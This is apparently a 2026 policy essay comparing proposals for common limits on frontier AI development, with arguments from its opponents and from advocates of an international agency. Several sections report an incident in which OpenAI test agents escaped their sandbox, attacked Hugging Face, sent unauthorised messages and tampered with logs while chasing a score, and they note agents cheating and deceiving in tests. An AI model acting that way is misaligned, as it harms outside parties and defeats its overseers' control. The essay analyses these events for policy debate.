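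Monitorability is how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing and why. OpenAI puts it first because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This order also makes sense because most other safeguards depend on people noticing when something goes wrong. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked out the agents' motive partly by reading their reasoning, and the break-in would have been much harder to explain if that reasoning had been unreadable.

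The two principles can conflict. Suppose a developer passes every test of its safeguards, but its next model would understand physics and politics so much better than any person that nobody could judge its advice. The second principle would let the developer continue, while the first might not. How strict the limit is depends on what "relative to people" means. A limit based on people working alone would rise slowly, but one based on people with AI assistants would rise with every improvement in AI and restrain very little. OpenAI doesn't choose between these readings, and says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

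### Can the documents be combined?

The proposals can be reconciled up to a point. The national institutes could write the tests, as OpenAI proposed in September, and governments could use the results to enforce the November thresholds in their own laws. Bank capital rules work roughly this way. On this reading, OpenAI gave up nothing in November, because in September it had opposed an international standard that required approval but had left governments free to require approval themselves. The July forum could then deny access to countries that didn't adopt the thresholds.

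OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, but does not say who would decide whether a developer has met them. If each developer judges its own safeguards, a hasty one will judge them generously, and careful ones will suffer the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI wants to remove. If an outside body can reject a developer's safeguards, the developer in effect needs that body's approval. The June blueprint denied CAISI that power, and OpenAI has not named another body to exercise it.

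The threshold would also apply earlier than the approvals OpenAI has rejected, which concern release. In November, OpenAI wrote of "progress beyond" a threshold, which most naturally includes training a more capable model and using it inside the company. That rule would be stricter than the one OpenAI declined to support in June and closer to what Amodei proposed the same month.

OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models grew more capable and harder to monitor. It may also have been writing for different readers, since the September paper was an appeal to an administration that has resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI. Its statements don't settle the question, but it would be settled if OpenAI supported a bill that specified who judges developers and what happens to those that fail.

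In July, Axios found the three leaders largely agreed on independent testing and American leadership, and differed mainly on whether government should have the final say. Jack Clark of Anthropic said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. The table compares the plans as they stood in December.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | An American standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government | The federal government, using tests by an agency or authorised private organisations | July: a US-led forum. September: each national government. November: not stated |
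| **When it binds** | After a voluntary stage with no end date | When Congress passes a law | July: when a country joins. September: if a government adopts the standards. November: not stated |
| **What triggers it** | A model that reaches benchmark thresholds and is approaching release | Computing power used in training; since November, plans to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as to release it | July: a request for access. September: frontier capability on benchmarks. November: reaching a capability threshold |
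| **How it reaches other countries** | Foreign developers must pass to sell in the United States | Agreements among democracies, then with authoritarian states where anyone can verify compliance | Access to American models, and standards shared through national institutes |
| **What follows failure** | No deployment in the United States, once the test is compulsory | Government can block or reverse a release; since November, it can also block training and internal use | July: loss of access. September: whatever national law provides. November: no progress past the threshold, with no named enforcer |

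## The case against common limits

Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI have each described a rule that could make every frontier developer wait. Their opponents mostly accept outside testing, better security or lawsuits over harm, but they oppose a common rule on when a company may go ahead. These opponents disagree about AI's effects. President Trump opposes limits because he thinks AI will determine which country prevails. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose many of the same limits, but they expect AI to change society over decades. If they are right, a lead of a few months matters much less than Trump thinks.

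### A slower America would lose its lead

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead. According to KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

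The opponents' argument depends on the American lead being small. Suppose the United States is four months ahead, and a rule delays each generation of American models by one month. If China doesn't slow down, it draws level after four generations. Anyone who believes that the leading country will gain lasting military and economic power would consider losing the lead a very large sacrifice for safety, particularly if the Chinese models were no safer.

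Trump's position on guardrails has shifted. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). Two weeks later he told Time magazine that the Justice Department and the FBI were his guardrail, and that Amodei's views were only "a little bit different" from his own (Anews, *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026). By November he was telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. He still refused any rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*,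 2026). China has in fact required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, though those rules are mainly about content.

Criminal law protects poorly against accidents. American hacking law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. Prosecutors also act after the damage is done. The administration has not relied on prosecution alone. It restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer, and Axios reports that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach is untenable.

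A better reply is that perhaps nobody can "win" AI at all. A column in Mint, *Data-centre slowdown*, argues that the first company to build a fully self-improving model might lead by only a month or two, because rivals would discover similar techniques and hire its staff. American companies already overtake one another regularly. If the same is true of countries, the United States could recover from losing the lead for a while. But nobody has built a fully self-improving model yet, and one might behave differently from the products that companies sell today. If the gap between leaders and followers grows as AI takes over more of the research, Trump is right about the stakes, although the leader would then also be running the most dangerous experiments.

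His argument applies to limits that bind only Americans. An agreement that also slowed China, and that Washington could verify, wouldn't put the United States second.

### Each company can slow down by itself

Mark Zuckerberg thinks a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary. In a post on 15 September, he wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace. He argues that people won't use an agent that ignores their instructions, and that a company whose model causes harm can expect to face consequences. He expects trust and alignment to become the most important differences between AI products. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking any rival to do the same.

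In the two-developer game, being hasty earns one point more than being careful. Zuckerberg is in effect claiming that customers and courts already remove that advantage. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, made a similar argument the same week. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he called safety an engineering matter rather than a legal one and said market pressure would hold companies accountable.

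The argument works best when a product fails its own buyers. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can leave and warn others. The argument works less well when the harm falls on outsiders. OpenAI was not selling the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could not punish it by cancelling a subscription to them.

Meta's delay is evidence that a company can hold back a product without a pact. But Zuckerberg described a later release, which need not slow training or internal use. Meta was also still catching up; *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) put its arrival at the frontier in October. Companies already at the frontier may find it harder to wait. According to a New York Times story relayed in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two OpenAI employees told executives months before the incident that nobody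 was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

That account comes from unnamed employees and emails the newspaper saw. If it is accurate, customers and the threat of lawsuits gave OpenAI too little reason to be careful before the break-in, although the company did pause afterwards at a cost. This fits the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatories by then and describes every company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

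To find out who is right, an outsider would have to see how companies handle safety problems that the public doesn't yet know about, while a rival is close behind. Press releases can't show this, because companies announce the delays they make but not the ones they decide against. Embedded evaluators could record these decisions. Zuckerberg accepts independent evaluators and wants a larger and more varied group of them. He also says Meta has committed to using most of its computing power on products for people rather than on a race to self-improvement. This is a kind of limit, but one that Meta sets and enforces itself.

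His refusal also weakens any voluntary plan, because if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down together, Meta could use the time to pass them. Forlini concludes that Meta has ended hopes of pacing, but the refusal is also a reason for a law that would cover Meta as well.

### The break-ins were engineering failures

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents. He says the agents that attacked Hugging Face did what people had asked them to do. OpenAI should have contained them, he says, but its sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks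 many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack.

LeCun also thinks that talk of extinction is itself harmful. He believes it frightens the public, damages the industry, and leads people inside the laboratories to make poor decisions. He blames much of this talk on effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI. A regulator that accepted his view would work on access controls and network monitoring rather than try to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone.

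LeCun is right about much of this. OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs for weeks, and its isolation of the agents failed. His claim that the agents did exactly as they were told is harder to accept. OpenAI wanted them to solve a hacking test inside a closed network, and it did not ask them to attack another company or tamper with logs. LeCun could answer that they pursued a high score, which is what their training rewarded. But that would mean developers have built systems that will break rules to get a score, which is close to what worries Bengio. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Bengio says that controlled tests had shown agents cheating and deceiving for months, and he describes the attack as a wake-up call.

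Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, agrees with LeCun's diagnosis but is less calm about it. She thinks it is a mistake to call an agent reckless, because software has only the purposes that its developers' choices give it. She sees the attack as evidence about OpenAI's safety procedures, so she wants the law to regulate the company through compulsory testing before release, compulsory incident reporting, liability for foreseeable harm, and conditions that a developer must meet before releasing an autonomous system. Governments inspect bridges even though engineers know how to build safe ones. If the incidents were easy to prevent and the company failed to prevent them, the case for a rule is stronger.

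WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped its control several other times. The company may be bad at security, or models may be becoming harder to contain. To test these explanations, a competent outside security team could build a sandbox and keep it unchanged while successive models worked inside it. If none escaped, LeCun would be right that good engineering is enough. If newer models began to escape, containment would have to improve as fast as capability, and a developer might need to wait for containment to catch up.

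GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete UK AISI's hardest cyberattack simulation, but its successors could, which points towards the second possibility. Breaking into a simulated company differs from escaping a sandbox, but both depend on finding weaknesses that the builder overlooked.

### Large companies can afford rules that small ones cannot

According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun worries less about extinction than about large companies shaping the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the same complaint when he called the companies behind the planned standards body a "cartel". The economist George Stigler made the general argument in 1971 that regulation tends to end up serving a few firms. Each of these firms often gains a great deal from a rule, so they have more reason to lobby than the millions of people who each lose a little.

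A rule with a high fixed cost favors large companies even if they don't lobby for it. Suppose passing a common assessment costs $20 million for each model. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that brings in $100 million. A developer that gives its model away may have no sales to cover the cost. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and government specialists that a certification process would require.

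Data protection offers some evidence that this happens. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The law may still have been worth having, but it helped the largest suppliers relative to the rest.

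Even a well-funded developer can't monitor how people use an open model or recall it after release, so a rule that required either would amount to a ban on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that losing open models would be a safety problem as well as an economic one. If most applications ran on a few models, a single flaw could expose all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies had the expertise to build the best models, only their own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

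Some critics distrust the regulators as well as the companies. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense and have little reason to care about long-term risks. It also claims that no government would seriously consider rules against AI systems acting on their own against human interests. That claim is out of date, since bills now before Congress would let officials block dangerous models.

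Defenders of common rules reply that small developers would be exempt. A $20 million assessment would add only 4% to the cost of a frontier model that took $500 million to train, and a government could test models free of charge. These measures would help most start-ups, but not an open developer whose model reached the threshold, because nobody could be sure that the model's safeguards would stay on after release. If the model was dangerous without them, the rule would burden that developer more than a closed rival because releasing the model openly would be more dangerous.

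After a few years, it is fairly easy to check whether a particular rule entrenches large companies. Officials could publish compliance costs as a share of training costs, the number of developers still at the frontier, and whether outsiders' models fail more often than those of the companies that helped write the tests. If only the founders of the standards body kept passing the tests, Gomez would have a strong case.

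### Early rules may aim at the wrong risks

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In 2023 and 2024 Amodei argued against detailed laws on the first ground, that the harms were not yet known. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough, but Narayanan and Kapoor disagree.

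*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, uses "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but only as fast as people and organisations could adapt. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, told the magazine Persuasion in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he expects AI's effects to unfold over decades because so much has to go right between a capable model and a useful result.

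In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can calculate how strict the rules should be. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a rule does 1 unit of harm to society and would prevent a catastrophe that does 1,000. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance, the rule prevents 10 units of harm on average and is worth adopting. At 0.01%, it prevents only 0.1 and does more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They also think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a forecast that reasonable people can reject.

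They are most critical of nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open models. They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which needs enriched uranium, AI has no physical bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would therefore have to control open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these controls would fail all at once, and society would have no other defences prepared.

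Opponents of common limits cite US restrictions on encryption as a warning. The government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Against cyberattacks, governments would fund AI-assisted security testing at hospitals, schools and power companies, and reward people who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made them standard tools.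 Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to be painless, and they concede that attackers had the advantage for a while when internet worms first appeared.

Their disagreement with Hassabis is smaller than it looks. They oppose making release conditional on passing a test, but they support transparency duties, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure.

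Derek Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because new abilities appear that even its developers did not expect. His essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) prompted Narayanan and Kapoor's reply in May. If he is right, defenders can't prepare for each danger in advance. Events since May have strengthened his side somewhat. Resilience takes time, since a hospital has to find money and staff before it can fix its systems, while AI's cyber capabilities double within months by UK AISI's estimates. A delay before release would give defenders some of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the American government's record on resilience is underwhelming. If officials reject limits and then fail to pay for resilience, the public would have neither protection.

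Governments can also answer Collingridge without guessing the future. *Radical Optionality*, a paper associated with the Institute for Law & AI, starts from deep uncertainty about what transformative AI will be able to do and concludes that governments should build the capacity to respond to many outcomes. Officials would hire experts and gather information now, and decide on limits later. This is close to what Fist and Khan recommend, and most of it would fit within a resilience policy.

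Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that compromise can't settle one part of the disagreement, which is whether to spread powerful AI widely. Spreading it would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend spreading it cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

Progress on recursive self-improvement would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs. In November he and Kapoor founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani, partly to look for one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and that resilience "must become central". They think most tests of self-improvement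 use tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has advanced fastest. In their own tests, agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers have so far rejected the resulting papers.

If reviewers regularly accepted such papers, it would be a clear sign that the framework needed revision. That sign might come late, because AI could greatly speed up a laboratory's work by doing the routine parts without ever writing a good paper alone. After METR reported in November on how fast AI research was accelerating, many people began to forecast self-improvement much sooner. In *AI #194*, Zvi takes the danger seriously but thinks some of them shifted their forecasts too far.

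### The law already reaches AI companies

Others see no need for a new system because companies can already slow down and have legal reasons to do so. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei in September to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, since a company could face enormous lawsuits if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks opposes licensing but saw merit in an industry body like the one Hassabis proposed.

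Sacks is right that no law stops a company from pausing, but his advice doesn't help a company that would pause only if its rivals did, which is the position Altman and Amodei say they are in. His point about lawsuits is stronger, and insurance could be used to test it. If insurers examined laboratories closely and charged careless ones much more, liability would be changing behaviour before an accident. If they refused to cover catastrophic harm, or charged every laboratory the same, liability would be having little effect.

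In Europe, those who think existing law is enough can point to the EU's AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, relies on it. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and can order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

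This is more than any American federal law requires, and it weakens the claim that binding rules for frontier AI are impractical. But the Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use that power. The Act also generally does not cover research and testing done before a model reaches the market, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

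## The case for a binding international agency

The EU can order a dangerous model off its market, but it has little control over a test in California that goes wrong before the model is on sale. Most countries have even less influence over frontier developers. Advocates of an international agency think company plans and American leadership can't solve this, because both leave the final decision to people who don't answer to the rest of the world. They want a body that answers to many governments and sets binding rules for developers. Its main task could be containing models during tests, checking them before release, or stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

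Britain's recent experience supports their case. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving UK AISI early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report. UK AISI, one of the leading foreign testers, therefore needed Washington's permission to do its work.

### Containment first

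On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They called for an international body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually be made public. Developers would initially keep frontier models "air-gapped", on computers with no connection to outside networks, and would accept independent oversight. CNA reports that the scientists think voluntary commitments are not enough. They want anyone building or testing such models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on a formal system.

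An air gap would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents needed the internet to reach it. But developers test many abilities by letting a model use real websites, and a convincing imitation of the internet is expensive to build. Air gaps can also fail. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is thought to have entered an isolated plant on a USB stick. And a model has to leave isolation before it can earn much money, so somebody must decide when the initial period ends. If the international body made that decision, it would in effect be licensing the model.

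The registry would be easier to set up. If one had existed in late May, when OpenAI staff first noticed the agents' unauthorised messages, a prompt report could have led other laboratories to check their own test environments weeks before the break-in. Keeping reports confidential at first makes sense, because a description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

### The call of 21 September

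Three weeks before the scientists' letter, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at the United Nations in New York. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
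- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The call was signed by 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission, though some press accounts described it as 22 countries demanding binding oversight. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other countries were Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The United States, China, Britain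 and France did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

The signatories also did not specify who would make testing mandatory. They addressed that demand to companies, but a company can only promise to test its own models. The proposed institution would convene states when a model crossed a threshold, and the states would then have to agree on what to do. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). If it worked the same way, it would refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

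Stubb and Støre kept the design vague partly to attract more countries. In a Politico interview relayed by DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb said he personally preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN, but he didn't want anyone to reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused. Neither leader asked for a slowdown.

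UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). On the same day, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the loss of human control. By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to two writers summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This was probably the same appeal, which had remained open for signature. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments, researchers and large AI companies met in Paris in November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. This was another pledge that left the creation of an agency for later.

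Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders misunderstood the problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says society is losing control of the companies, not of the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and companies could carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing AI and hacking laws instead, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would be quicker where the law already applies, but an accident during a test could fall outside both kinds of law.

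### What middle powers can withhold

In an October article for Project Syndicate, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, a former UN official, argue that middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the superpowers, shouldn't wait for Washington. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. According to PYMNTS, they want these countries to let a company sell in their combined markets only if it tests its models before deployment and accepts independent audits. The countries would also pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and monitor incidents together. They would then bring a joint agenda, including red lines that no developer may cross, to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

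These economies produce more than a quarter of the world's output, so a company would lose a lot by leaving them. How much safety they could get in return depends on how they write the rule. Suppose a developer earns 25% of its revenue in their markets and loses 5% of its revenue in any market where it must wait for the tests.

If the rule covers only sales inside the coalition, the developer can delay release there and release the model everywhere else immediately. This costs it 5% of 25%, or 1.25%, of its total revenue. The developer has complied, but while the testers are still working, someone abroad could use the model to attack a hospital in the coalition.

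Suppose the coalition instead refuses to buy anything from a developer that has released an untested frontier model anywhere. The developer can delay release worldwide until the model is tested and lose 5% of its revenue, or stop selling to the coalition and lose 25%, so it has a strong reason to wait. A country that provides only 2% of the developer's revenue couldn't achieve this alone, because the developer would lose less by leaving that market than by waiting. In this example, the coalition needs to account for more than 5% of the developer's revenue.

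The developer could instead sell the coalition an older model, or use its best one only for its own research. A test before release would not cover internal use, but audits of the whole company could if auditors were allowed to see unreleased models. The developer could also withdraw temporarily and let disappointed customers pressure their governments. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld a new Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Or the developer could ask Washington for help. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules burdened American companies, and the stricter version of the rule would be an obvious target.

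Each member would also be tempted to admit the model early and quietly, benefiting from it while the others kept up the pressure. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a column by Gideon Rachman, argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A country finds it harder to refuse a model as it becomes more dependent on it.

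Suppliers may have more leverage than customers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. Cutting off new chips would restrict training as well as sales, though developers could keep using the chips they already had. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier models. Forethought thinks that, at a much later stage, allies might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres to enforce the deal. It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to this.

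Few of the countries with the most leverage have committed to an agency. The Netherlands signed in September, but South Korea, Japan, India and Brazil were not among the original signatories. The Dutch company ASML also needs American parts, so the United States could retaliate against the Netherlands.

BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an anonymous adviser at a policy meeting in Ottawa, who said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant said that many staff at American laboratories wanted middle powers to step in because they didn't trust their own government. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* similarly argues that neither superpower is likely to lead on safety and that past AI summits have mostly produced empty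 declarations.

Critics think middle powers should use their limited influence differently. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and might even lead. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates to turn from global governance to national interests. Analysts at Brookings support a collective effort with the modest aim of keeping enough choice and bargaining power to avoid subordination. Adopting frontier AI would make these countries more valuable customers, which would help LaForge and Orr's plan, but it would also make a boycott more painful for them unless they could easily switch suppliers.

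### Red lines and a conditional ban

Other advocates start from what AI must never do. More than 200 prominent people endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025, including Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. According to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), the signatories wanted governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, six months before LaForge and Orr's target of June 2027.

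CoinGeek's examples include weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaigners argue that agreement is realistic because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already have similar limits in their own safety policies. But those policies are voluntary, and negotiators would still have to define the terms. A ban on "uncontrolled release" might not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release them. A ban on letting such agents reach any outside system without permission would cover them, and an investigator could check compliance using network records.

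The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, goes further. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatories at the time, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon.

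Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, said the statement's proposed prohibition was not a ban in the usual sense but a "proposal to require adequate safety measures", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Drug regulation works this way, since a company can't sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe. But a drug regulator follows a set procedure and makes a decision, whereas the statement names nobody to judge whether scientists agree. Researchers as far apart as Bengio and Yann LeCun might never agree, so a temporary prohibition could become permanent. It could also fail to stop anything, because a developer could keep improving its models while denying that the next one would be superintelligent.

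### A treaty with numbers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, tried to close that loophole in a draft treaty published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training, which inspectors can measure more easily than intelligence. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using safe existing AI applications.

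The treaty's upper limit on computing power for training is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and about a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The treaty would therefore end frontier training as companies now practise it.

To enforce these limits, members would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of full speed would perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. A hidden cluster of that size would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, enough to train a small model, but about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

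Better training methods would weaken the limit. If they cut the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds every year, after three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 2.7 × 10²⁵ achieve today. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is perhaps the draft's most intrusive part, because a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads, which makes it harder to inspect than a stock of chips.

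Members could punish a violator with sanctions. If they had credible evidence that someone was about to build superintelligence, they could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack its data centre, even in a country outside the treaty. An attack on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI's leaders accept such risks because they believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. A government that put the probability at 1% would have much less reason to sign. The researchers concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

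### Outsiders, power and delay

Countries outside an agreement matter more for some rules than for others. An incident registry is useful with only 20 members and improves with each new one, but a single outsider with enough chips could cause a ban on superintelligence to fail. Many states have been reluctant to sign even weak pledges on AI. At a military AI summit in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration, as The Free Press Journal reports in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

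The 1987 Montreal Protocol is one model for getting countries to join a binding agreement. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. This made joining the better choice, and eventually every UN member did. But the United States, then the largest producer, supported the treaty from the start, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. If an AI agreement without the United States and China used the same approach, it would be restricting trade with the countries that make the product its members want. Stubb argues that guardrails are in both countries' interest, so he wants them to take part.

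A strong agency could also be dangerous. Its inspectors would see the secrets of every frontier laboratory, and governments would try to obtain them. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. If the agency could approve or refuse training, whoever controlled its board might decide which countries get the most powerful AI. Negotiators could limit this danger by having the agency measure and report while states make the decisions, but that would make it more like the weaker institution proposed in September. Advocates can point out that power is already concentrated in a few companies and two governments. Bengio warned at the Ottawa meeting that others could use advanced AI "simply to dominate us economically".

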